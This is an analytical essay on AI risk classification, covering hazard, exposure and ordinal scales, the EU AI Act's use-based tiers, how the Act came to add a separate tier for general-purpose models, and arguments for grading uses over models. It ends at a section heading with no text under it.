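# Whether a single risk scale can span narrow tools and general-purpose agents

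## Narrow tools, general-purpose agents and what a risk scale measures

An AI risk scale sorts AI by the harm it might do, usually so that riskier AI carries heavier duties. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies all have such scales, but they don't all sort the same thing. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by use, with separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sort their own models by what they can do. Many of the standards behind these scales predate general-purpose models, which now cause the most concern. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that standards bodies developed most of them for "narrow" AI, meaning AI with one job.

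A single risk scale for narrow tools and general-purpose agents would score a program that ranks job applications alongside one that reads email, browses the web and spends money. Whether such a scale can work depends on what exactly it rates and how people want to use the scores.

### Models, systems and agents

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched policy documents, standards and academic papers. They found roughly twice as many definitions of an AI system as of an AI model, and many of the definitions were vague about the boundary between the two. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of its architecture (the layout of the calculation) and its parameters (the numbers set during training), while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that takes in inputs and passes on outputs. On this account,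 a model can't act. In a game-playing AI, for example, the model computes a probability for each possible move, and the software around it makes the move.

Sun and colleagues cite a case in which the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese app, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because parts of the app outside the model had led it to produce the obscene output.

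Models also differ in how many things they can do. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to training. The builder of a narrow, or "task-specific", tool chooses one task and trains a model to reproduce the known answers to a set of examples. The builder of a general-purpose language model blanks out words in a very large body of text and trains the model to fill them in. A model that gets good at this can also do many things nobody trained it for, such as drafting legal documents, writing children's stories or helping with code. The AI Act's definition mentions this style of training, but its main test is whether a model is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".

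The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can use tools and interact with its surroundings, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web, to pursue goals with little or no human oversight.

Four invented products will do as test cases:

- The hiring tool ranks job applications. Its developer trained it on past applications and their outcomes, and a recruiter reads its list from the top.
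- The protein-design model proposes new proteins with properties that a scientist asks for. Laboratories use it to look for drugs.
- The general-purpose model is for sale to developers, who build it into tutoring apps, customer service, code editors and products that its provider never hears about.
- The agent is one product built on that general-purpose model. Its user connects an email account, a browser and a payment card, and it answers mail, books travel and buys things.

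The protein-design model is hard to classify. It works in only one field, so it is narrow in the everyday sense. Yet Bengio and colleagues count broad predictors of biomolecular structure, such as AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because people can adapt them to a variety of tasks, while their glossary describes AI tools for biology as specialised models. Both descriptions are fair because generality comes in degrees, so a scheme that requires a yes or a no has to set a cutoff.

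A developer could build much the same hiring tool by giving the general-purpose model a page of instructions on how to rank applications, and recruiters might never notice the difference. A scheme that grades uses would rate the two versions the same, while one that grades the underlying model would rate them differently.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is what a thing could do in the wrong conditions. Ziosi and colleagues, following an international standard, describe it as an inherent property, condition or state that can cause harm, and give high voltage and disease-causing organisms as examples. Exposure is how many people or processes the hazard reaches, how often, and under what conditions. A high-voltage cable is as hazardous on a pylon as it would be in a playground, but hardly anyone touches the one on the pylon. Risk depends on both. It is the probability of harm combined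 with its severity, which is how safety standards define it and how Bengio and colleagues do too. (General management standards use the word more loosely, for any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, welcome effects included.)

| Example | Hazard | What exposure depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | Ranks qualified people too low, perhaps some groups more than others | How many applicants go through it; whether recruiters look past the top of the list |
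| Protein-design model | Can propose a toxin as well as a drug | Who has access; whether they can make the protein |
| General-purpose model | Many: false statements, insecure code, help with crime | Which products developers build on it, and for whom |
| Agent | Sends, deletes or buys the wrong thing | Which accounts it can reach; spending limits; how often a person approves its actions |

Exposure alone can greatly change how much harm a tool does. Suppose the hiring tool wrongly buries one qualified applicant in a hundred. The same tool would then bury two people a year at a firm with 200 qualified applicants annually, and 20,000 on a recruitment platform with 2 million.

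Nobody can fill in the exposure column properly for the general-purpose model. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "what-if" analysis, in which the assessor lists the situations where people might deploy a system and works through the legal consequences of each. It describes the situations for the most capable general-purpose models as a superset of those for the Act's high-risk systems. The hiring tool's list is short, while the general-purpose model's list includes hiring among many other uses.

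Capability tests measure something close to hazard. They show what a model can do, but not who will use it that way or who will be affected. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capability an "imperfect proxy for risk" and lists some factors it omits: how many malicious people use the model, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared.

Capability is closely related to hazard but does not determine it. The hiring tool hurts people when it ranks badly, so a more capable version is, other things being equal, safer. A more capable protein-design model is more hazardous, because skill at designing drugs is also skill at designing poisons. Much of the agent's hazard comes from its connections, such as an attached payment card. The agent runs on the same parameters as the general-purpose model, so a test of the model alone gives the same result for both and misses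 that hazard. Ziosi and colleagues find this gap in many companies' safety frameworks, which concentrate on capabilities and pay less systematic attention to what a system has access to and where people deploy it.

A risk tier based on use reflects the kind of exposure but hardly the amount. Software that ranks job applications affects who gets an interview, while the same software ranking a playlist affects which song comes next. It can misrank in both settings, but a use-based scheme places them far apart because of who bears the mistake. A small firm and a recruitment platform that both use the software to rank applications land in the same tier, even though the platform exposes more people to its mistakes.

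Neither approach on its own accounts for a change in access. Suppose a laboratory keeps the protein-design model on one offline machine, then publishes its parameters for download a year later. The model's capability and intended purpose are the same, but access has widened from a few dozen people to anyone with a suitable computer.

### What a scale is for

People want different things from a risk scale, and some of them need a better scale than others.

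Risk scales are most often used to set duties. A law or company policy sets a cut-off, and systems above it face extra requirements. The scale has to rank systems for this, but how far a system is above the cut-off doesn't matter. People must be able to tell which side a system is on when the duty begins, which is often before release. The cut-off for a tier is in effect a legal definition, and Sun and colleagues ask that every element of a legal definition correspond to something observable or documentable.

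A regulator also has to decide which systems to inspect first. If 400 systems share the top tier and the staff can inspect only 40, the regulator has to rank the systems within that tier. A ranking is enough if every inspection takes the same amount of time. But if inspecting the agent takes ten times as long as inspecting the hiring tool, the regulator needs some idea of whether the longer inspection would also prevent ten times as much harm.

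Comparing options is even more demanding. A company might have the budget either to move the hiring tool from "high" to "medium" or to move the agent from "medium" to "low". Each is one step down, but which does more good depends on the size of the steps, and tiers don't measure that.

The standard vocabulary for this comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* by the psychologist Stevens (1946), which classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 to 10. The gap between 3 and 4 on that scale need not equal the gap between 8 and 9. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Celsius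 is an interval scale, so 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. A ratio scale, such as mass in kilograms, has equal steps and a true zero.

Risk tiers are ordinal, so their average depends on which numbers are assigned to them. Suppose one company has a low-tier system and a high-tier system, and another has two medium-tier systems. If the tiers are numbered 1, 2 and 3, both companies average 2. If they are numbered 1, 2 and 10, the first company looks worse, by 5.5 to 2. If they are numbered 1, 9 and 10, the second looks worse, by 9 to 5.5. All three numberings preserve the order of the tiers, so the tiers alone give no reason to prefer one of these results over the others.

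Equal steps between tiers are not enough to justify adding tier numbers across different numbers of systems. The scale also needs a true zero, meaning a zero that stands for no risk. Without a true zero, the comparison depends on where the numbering starts. One high-tier system and three low-tier systems both total 3 if the tiers are numbered 1, 2, 3, but they total 2 and 0 if the tiers are numbered 0, 1, 2.

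Stevens conceded that psychologists routinely average ordinal scores and often learn something from it, and that the error depends on how unequal the steps are. That is a reasonable defence of averaging questionnaire scores, but a poor one for a risk scale whose bottom step separates a nuisance from an injury and whose top step might separate ten deaths from ten thousand.

The scale's zero is also a problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests comparing a model's risk with that of standard tools such as internet searches, so that zero means the model adds no risk beyond theirs. It also warns of a slippery slope, in which each more dangerous model makes the next one look acceptable. In Stevens's terms, the zero moves, so the protein-design model could score high this year and close to zero next year, once a similar model is free to download,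 even though its capabilities haven't changed.

Even the order of risks can be wrong if it is based on cruder ratings. A risk matrix is a grid that combines ratings of an event's frequency and severity into one risk level. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) compares two fuel leaks under a military standard. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top rating for frequency. The first leak's severity is rated negligible, which makes its risk "medium", while the second's is rated marginal or critical, which makes its risk "high". But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much fuel as the second.

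(This assumes that damage goes by total weight. If 10 pounds at once does something that a steady dribble doesn't, the matrix may be right after all.)

The hiring tool and the protein-design model differ in much the same way as the two leaks. The hiring tool constantly does small harms, while the protein-design model might, on rare occasions, do a large one. So an ordinal scale is enough for tiers if the order is right, but checking the order may require actual quantities, not just ranks.

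Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can leave out uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when used to compare different fields. They also note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lets a company express its risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", as a grid, or as ranges of percentages and euros. Each format may suit the company that picks it, but a regulator who receives "moderate" from one company and a range in euros from another can't tell which risk is larger.

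### Ranking, units and duties

The dispute over a single scale involves at least three questions, and answering yes to one doesn't require answering yes to the others.

Ranking all the systems requires comparing every pair, and the comparisons must be consistent. If A is riskier than B and B is riskier than C, then C can't be riskier than A. The agent without a spending limit is clearly riskier than the same agent with one. The hiring tool and the protein-design model are hard to compare, and the general-purpose model is hard to compare with almost anything, because its place in the ranking depends partly on products that don't exist yet. A scheme that ranks some pairs and leaves the others open still provides some information, though it falls short of a single scale.

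Harms would be commensurable if they could be measured in one unit, so that some amount of discrimination equalled some amount of poisoning, in money, years of life or anything else. This is similar to Euclid's idea that two lengths have a common measure when both are whole multiples of some other length, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A common unit would also allow harms to be ranked, but things can be ranked without one, as the minerals are. Ziosi and colleagues observe that economic, physical, societal and rights-based harms "may seem incommensurable", and they leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable however well it does on the others.

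Even if the hiring tool and the protein-design model had exactly the same score, in a unit that everyone accepts, no measurement could settle whether they should carry the same duties. Sensible duties for the hiring tool would include checking whether it ranks equally qualified people from different groups alike, and giving rejected applicants a way to object. These would not make it harder for someone to produce a toxin. The protein-design model would call for checks on customers and protection against theft of its parameters, which would not help job applicants. A regulator could fully accept the common unit and still write separate rules for each system, using the score only to decide how much expense each set of rules may impose.

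## How general-purpose models broke the European Union's use-based tiers

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal graded AI systems by use, which did not work well for a model with thousands of uses. Before it became law, lawmakers added a second set of grades for general-purpose models and left the first largely unchanged.

### The 2021 tiers

Amnesty International (2021) counted four levels of risk in the proposal. The highest level covered practices that the law would ban, such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) by public authorities. The second covered high-risk systems, which companies could sell only after meeting a long list of requirements. The third covered systems that might manipulate or mislead people, which carried transparency duties. In the version that the Council of the EU (2021) circulated for comment, those duties applied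 to AI that interacts with people, recognises emotions or sorts people by bodily traits, among other things. The fourth level covered all other AI, which had no new duties.

Under the proposal, a system was high-risk if it performed a safety function in a product that safety law already covered, such as a lift or a medical device, or if its use was listed in Annex III, which included education, immigration, critical infrastructure and hiring. The provider of a high-risk system had to manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and show that the system was accurate and secure.

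Both routes depended on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The duties began before the first sale, so the provider's description was about the best available evidence of how the system would be used. Relying on that description also let a company work out its duties in advance without measuring anything.

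Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the use-based tiers to product-safety law and argue that they suited the AI lawmakers had in mind. In a February 2020 white paper, the Commission had already proposed judging an AI application by its sector and intended use. Some of the best-known scandals of the preceding years involved statistical software built for a single task. COMPAS, for example, used a few facts, such as age and number of earlier arrests, to predict whether an American defendant would reoffend. ProPublica found in 2016 that it was biased against Black defendants.

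The Commission's definition of AI had shifted in the same direction, from systems that analyse their environment and take actions with some autonomy in 2018 to software that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions in 2021. The 2018 definition is closer to the agents now on sale.

### Where the classification fails

A developer working through the proposal had four questions to answer, roughly in this order:

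1. Is the system for a prohibited practice?
2. Does it do a safety job in a regulated product, or is it such a product itself?
3. Is its intended purpose on the list of high-risk uses?
4. Does it interact with people, or do anything else that calls for disclosure?

For the hiring tool, the answers to the first two questions are no and the answer to the third is yes, because the list covers software that screens or ranks job applicants. The tool is therefore high-risk. Its developer chose the training data, trained the model and wrote the instructions, so the developer can meet every requirement. Uuk (2026) contrasts the hiring tool with a spam filter in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. The filter also uses patterns in past examples to sort messages, but the answers to all four questions are no, so it carries no new duties.

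The first two questions have the same answers for a general-purpose model, but the third is harder to answer. The provider's documents describe a model that answers questions, writes text and helps with code. None of those uses is on the list, so a literal reading puts the model in the transparency tier or below, although some customer will certainly build hiring software on it. Treating every possible use as intended is no better a solution, because the model would then be high-risk even when it writes children's stories. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) make the general point in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that general-purpose AI has no specific purpose by which to assign it to a risk category.

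Use-based tiers can handle a system with more than one purpose. In its 2022 policy paper *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technology, gives the example of an image-recognition system that can identify both skin cancer and potholes. The system has two intended purposes, and its provider could look up the tier for each. The method fails when nobody can list all of a system's purposes.

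A longer list of high-risk uses would not have helped either. The proposal allowed the Commission to add uses to Annex III, but the provider of a general-purpose model could still truthfully say that it had not built the model for any added use. Amnesty International objected more broadly that the level of risk also depends on where people deploy a system, so nobody can fully determine it in advance. This is also true of the hiring tool, as the comparison between a small firm and a large recruitment platform showed, but the hiring tool's tier is at least a reasonable first guess.

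The proposal still regulated hiring software built on a general-purpose model, and it put the duties on whoever built the software. Mozilla (2022) pointed out that under Article 28, a company that adapted a general-purpose system to a specific purpose, or trained it further on its own data, would take on all of the provider's obligations.

Both versions of the hiring tool are high-risk, whether trained from scratch or made by giving a general-purpose model a page of instructions. But the company that wrote the instructions has to vouch for training data it has never seen and a model it can't inspect. The Future of Life Institute, drawing on work by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, warned that this might be too much for small companies and perhaps technically impossible. The tiers could still be used to identify the dangerous use, but only after the model was on the market,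 and the burden then fell on a company that could do little about the model.

### From an exemption to a separate track

The Future of Life Institute raised the problem less than four months after the Commission published its proposal. Brakel's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), dated 4 August, predicted that future systems would be even more general than GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. It recommended assessing the risks of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses. Eryk (2021), in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, gave the example of an AI that assesses students' performance. The proposal would regulate that use, but not the same AI's biased recommendations in educational materials.

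An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit. A different country chairs the Council every six months and drafts its compromises. Slovenia held the chair in November 2021 and proposed an exemption for general-purpose systems. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the Slovenian presidency declared that these systems have no intended purpose in the law's sense, and that selling or using one should not trigger any of the requirements. *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), a note by the think tank Open Future, explains that the exemption would end where somebody combined the system with a high-risk application. The exemption was quite consistent with the Commission's draft, which based the requirements on a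 system's intended purpose and so gave no basis for applying them to a system without one.

France took over the presidency next. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records that the French text of May 2022 deleted the exemption and covered general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems". Their providers would take on some of the high-risk duties and cooperate with the companies that built on their systems. The test had changed from what a provider intends a system for to what someone might use it for. That closes the loophole, but it is a poor way to grade general-purpose models, because nearly all of them could be put to a high-risk use, so the largest model on the market and a much weaker one would both qualify.

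The Future of Life Institute wanted stricter rules. Its 2022 paper proposed that general-purpose systems fully meet the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, meet the other high-risk requirements as far as possible, and pass an assessment by an outside body before sale. It argued that a flaw in a shared model spreads to everything people build on it. Researchers had found an anti-Muslim bias in one such system. Similar biases could appear in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots, where small companies would discover them only by experimenting.

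The Czech Republic chaired the Council in the second half of 2022 and kept the French approach. Its version left the Commission to work out later how the high-risk requirements applied to general-purpose systems, and exempted providers that in good faith ruled out every high-risk use in their instructions. The definition that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, quotes from this text covers systems "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions". Much therefore depended again on the provider's statement about its own product, which had caused the original problem.

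In September 2022, trade associations led by BSA, which represents software companies, objected to including general-purpose AI and asked the EU to keep the duties on high-risk uses. A month later, ten civil-society groups argued the opposite in a letter excerpted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). They asked lawmakers to divide responsibility between developers and users according to their control, resources and capabilities, and noted that only a handful of rich companies built these systems. Mozilla similarly argued that a law doesn't work if it puts the key duties on only one side. The industry groups had a point, since the deployer knows the use and the model's developer often doesn't, but the developer is usually the only one who can change the model.

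OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position, the Czech compromise. By January ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to Gstrein and colleagues. Parliament did not settle its own position until June 2023. It included separate rules for "foundation models", the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Gstrein and colleagues say these rules aimed to catch problems such as language biases early in development, whatever the final application. Parliament also wanted more testing for performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity. These duties no longer depended on the model's intended or possible uses.

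The rules for general-purpose AI were among the most contested points when Parliament and Council negotiated that autumn. In a note to the member states, the Council's presidency suggested that national authorities supervise AI systems and a new AI Office supervise general-purpose models centrally. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session.

### Two scales in one law

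The resulting Act has one set of tiers for systems and another for models. Uuk lists what it requires of model providers. All of them must write technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, except that a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence owes only the last two. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must meet all four requirements whatever the licence, and must also evaluate their models, test them against deliberate attacks, protect them from intruders, and report serious incidents.

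The EU's AI Act grades AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by what they can do, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

Both sets of rules can apply to one product. The hiring tool trained from scratch is only on the scale for systems, but the version built on a general-purpose model is also on the scale for models. The model's provider answers to the AI Office for the duties on models, and the company that wrote the instructions answers to a national authority for the duties on high-risk systems. That company now has a right to information about the model, which partly addresses Mozilla's complaint, but it must still meet the high-risk duties itself.

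The agent sits less comfortably. The model inside it is on the scale for models, perhaps in the top class. The agent as a system answers mail and books travel, and neither use is on the high-risk list, so the rules for systems require little more than telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Connecting a payment card doesn't change that. (The Commission took up systems with many purposes in draft guidelines in 2026.)

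Under the Act, a hiring tool can be "high-risk" and a model can have "systemic risk", but the Act doesn't rank these categories by how dangerous they are. The labels are enough for setting duties, but not for deciding whether to inspect the tool or the model first.

### Whether ChatGPT broke the law

According to Boine and Rolnick, European policymakers realised after ChatGPT's release that the Act had a significant gap, and their late additions fit the Act poorly. Gstrein and colleagues also say that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised legislators. Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, calls this account incomplete. Uuk says that people had spotted the gap early, ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore", and the EU then adapted its draft as a legislature should.

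Uuk is right about the dates. The institute's position paper, the Slovenian exemption, the French reversal and the drafting of the Council's position all came before ChatGPT. Boine and Rolnick give further evidence that the technology was not a surprise, noting that GPT-3 was available in June 2020, ten months before the Commission published its proposal. They attribute the omission of general-purpose models to path dependence, meaning that the Commission kept to the approach of its white paper after the technology had moved on. The tiers had this gap when they were published, and if Boine and Rolnick are right, the drafters can't blame it on bad luck.

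It is less clear whether the EU closed this gap. Uuk, who helped shape the rules for general-purpose models, gives a generous account. It presents the Slovenian text as an early hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, but that text proposed exempting it. Under the final Act, a provider still won't find its general-purpose model on the list of high-risk uses, just as it wouldn't have in 2021. Lawmakers kept the question of use and added one about capability, which a provider can answer. This improves the law as a whole, because somebody now has duties for the model itself, but it hardly repairs the use-based tiers.

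ChatGPT's release may have determined how the EU repaired its tiers. Before it, the Council was trying to extend the use-based tiers to general-purpose systems. Afterwards, Parliament wrote rules that applied to models regardless of their use. Without ChatGPT, something like the Council's version might well have become law, though this is a guess. The Future of Life Institute's 2022 paper mentions that Axel Voss, a member of Parliament, was already proposing to cover general-purpose systems by then, so some of the pressure for duties on their developers existed anyway.

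### Postponed duties and the start of enforcement

The Act was supposed to take effect in stages, with most of the high-risk duties starting in August 2026. Parliament voted to change this on 16 June 2026, as the text adopted by the European Parliament (2026) shows. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and came into force on 27 July. People usually call it the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main dates are now these:

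| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the duties for models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
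| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The amending law attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national authorities. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended it to August 2025, and Europe's standards bodies missed both dates. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and writes that Brussels only bought itself time. That is fair as far as the tiers go, because the postponement doesn't change how the Act sorts systems.

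The delay's effects can also outlast the cut-off. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk system before that date, it can keep selling the same type without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool that reaches the market in time could therefore remain outside the high-risk rules until its developer significantly changes its design.

Other amendments give intended purpose more weight in one place and less in another. One narrows the product-safety route into the high-risk tier. A component now has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Features for convenience or efficiency don't count, though a component whose failure would endanger people still does. The new bans, by contrast, cover both systems that a provider intends for making the forbidden images and systems that lack adequate safeguards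 and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". An image generator with many innocent uses can fall under the second part whatever its provider says it is for. During the original negotiations, ALLAI had recommended applying "reasonably foreseeable use", a familiar idea from product-safety law, to general-purpose AI, in a paper that ALLAI (2023) later summarised. Lawmakers have now adopted something close to it for one narrow class of harm.

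The amending law also changes who supervises products that are on both scales. The AI Office supervises both a general-purpose model and a system built on it if the same company or corporate group develops them, with some exceptions. If the provider of the general-purpose model also sold the agent, a single regulator could examine both together. A hiring product from another company would normally stay with a national authority.

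As of December 2026, the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added late, but no hiring tool has to meet the high-risk duties yet. The Commission can demand information from model providers, evaluate their models, restrict access to the market and, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

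In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same issue covers an open letter in which three policy organisations, joined by co-signatories including members of Parliament and researchers, complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check such claims, including how much computing power a provider has used and what its evaluations found.

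## The case for grading uses

The case for grading uses rests on the claim that a model harms nobody until somebody builds it into a product and the product rejects an applicant, invents a court ruling or helps a thief. On this view, a regulator should grade the application, meaning the system together with its setting and the people it affects. A single scale can then cover every kind of AI. A hiring tool has one application and gets one grade. A general-purpose model gets no grade, but each product that developers build on it does, so a story-writing app might rank low and a product for screening job applicants high.

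The EU's use-based tiers had no place for a general-purpose model. Supporters of grading by use would reply that a model doesn't need one.

### Four differences between narrow and general-purpose AI

Wang and colleagues make the fullest recent argument for this view. They begin with bills that confuse the two kinds of AI. A New York bill defined AI as software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, which describes the hiring tool, but some of its provisions dealt with the theft of model parameters and were clearly meant for generative models. A New Mexico bill had the reverse problem. It would have required developers to disclose who owned their datasets and which factors in the data produced an output. The hiring tool's developer could do this, but the provider of a model trained on a large part of the web could not.

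The first of their four differences is that most narrow tools share a purpose, helping people make decisions about other people, while general-purpose models have no common purpose. Software that scores borrowers, screens tenants or ranks applicants can be unfair in much the same ways, so one set of rules about discrimination and explanation suits all of it. Colorado passed a law along these lines in 2024. The uses of a general-purpose model raise worries unrelated to one another, such as unsuitable content in a children's story, leaked client secrets at a law firm and security holes in a program.

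A rule for the model has to apply to all of these uses, so it can't address the particular dangers of any one of them. The uses share little beyond the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. Regulators therefore base their rules on those properties, and the rules end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". For example, a duty to report training compute would apply to every product built on the model but wouldn't protect job applicants.

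The second difference is in testing. The hiring tool's developer can hold back some past applications, have the tool rank them, and compare the ranking with the real outcomes. Everyone knows what the test is for and what inputs to expect, and a second tester can repeat it. For a general-purpose model, testers write questions that are supposed to measure broad abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues consider the link between those scores and real work "often quite tenuous", partly because other companies later change the model's behaviour with instructions and further training. They criticise SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, for requiring developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm. (A test for one dangerous skill has a clearer target, so it escapes some of this criticism.)

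General-purpose models also raise legal problems that narrow tools mostly didn't. Text and images can infringe copyright or libel someone, and a cloned voice can be used in a fraud. Each kind of risk has its own experts and practices. Copyright lawyers have long-standing tests for telling a new work from a copy, while specialists in biological and nuclear weapons try to prevent disasters whose probability nobody can estimate. Wang and colleagues warn that one framework for all of AI could overlook the people who know each field best. Their argument favours grading uses, but it fits poorly with a single scale, because it implies that a copyright risk and a weapons risk should carry different duties even if they had the same grade.

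The last difference is the distance between the developer and the harm. The developer of a narrow tool usually knows the customer and the job. The provider of a general-purpose model may be several companies away from the injured person, and courts seldom hold a company liable for harm it couldn't foresee. Telephone makers, for example, aren't liable for crimes that people plan by telephone. Blame is also harder to divide than with ordinary components, because once a company has trained a model further on its own data, nobody can neatly separate that company's contribution from the original model. Wang and colleagues still hold model providers responsible, because there are only a few of them, they control their models, and everyone else depends on them.

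### What the model can't see

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reach a similar conclusion by studying misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself is ordinary. It might mention a deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. Only the file is malicious, and the model never receives it. A provider could therefore stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing ordinary emails too.

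They say much the same about disinformation. Research they cite found that true but misleading posts did about 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. A propagandist could have a scrupulously accurate model summarise news stories, then add the misleading context separately. On biological weapons, they wrote in 2024 that information about pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cells safely, and spreading the pathogen. Most questions along the way would be about ordinary bioengineering.

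If the same output is harmless in one setting and harmful in another, a grade for the model can't reflect the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where the output arrives, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally made another exception for sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine who consented. A provider can still block all sexual images, which they consider a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas blocking all emails would be hard to justify. This concession is larger than it looks, because whether a rule for the model makes sense then depends on how much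 legitimate use it would block, which differs from one capability to the next.

The argument also depends on how an attacker divides up the work. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the same two authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes an attacker whose own program finds targets, requests a personalised email for each one, and later exploits the stolen passwords. Only that program contains the whole plan. But if the attacker hands the entire job to an agent, the plan is in the agent's instructions. An agent that handles someone's mail and payments also has access to a lot of context about that person. The essay answers that giving AI so much personal information creates its own dangers, such as leaks. That is a good reason not to connect the accounts, but the agent's users have already done so for convenience.

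### Technological neutrality

Lawyers call a law technologically neutral if it governs what a technology does, regardless of how the technology does it. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, identifies three ideas in the term: products that do the same job should face the same rules, a law should keep working as technology changes, and governments shouldn't choose which technology wins. (Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell access to general-purpose models, gave the project support or input.) Grading by use satisfies the first idea almost automatically, since both versions of the hiring tool get the same grade.

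Wang and colleagues illustrate the alternative with genetically modified crops. They say the EU's rules targeted plants that breeders had altered with recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material from different sources. Seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes. The resulting crops had commercially useful new traits and fell outside the rules, but they may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls such products "perverse innovations". A rule about a crop's effects on health and the environment would have covered both methods. Similarly, a rule that applies above some amount of training compute gives developers a reason to reach the same capability with less compute.

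Definitions based on function can also become outdated, as telecommunications law shows. In 2002 the EU defined a communications network by its function of carrying signals, and Meyers and colleagues note that the definition has accommodated many new technologies since. The matching definition of a communications service seemed equally neutral, but it excluded internet calling services because they ran on other companies' networks, even though their customers were also making telephone calls. The unequal rules caused complaints until the EU rewrote the definition. A list of AI uses could become outdated in the same way. An entry written for software that ranks job applications might not cover an agent that looks for candidates and invites a few of them to apply.

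Meyers and colleagues accept a technical criterion where it is a reasonable proxy for risk, but they doubt that training compute will remain one. They mention the number of users as a more neutral threshold, since risk grows with the number of people exposed. This would supply the measure of exposure that use-based tiers lack, but the result depends on whom the regulator counts. Only a few recruiters use the hiring tool, while its mistakes affect the applicants. Any count would also put the protein-design model near the bottom because only a few dozen scientists use it, even if one of them could start an epidemic with it.

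### Whether use-based tiers measure risk

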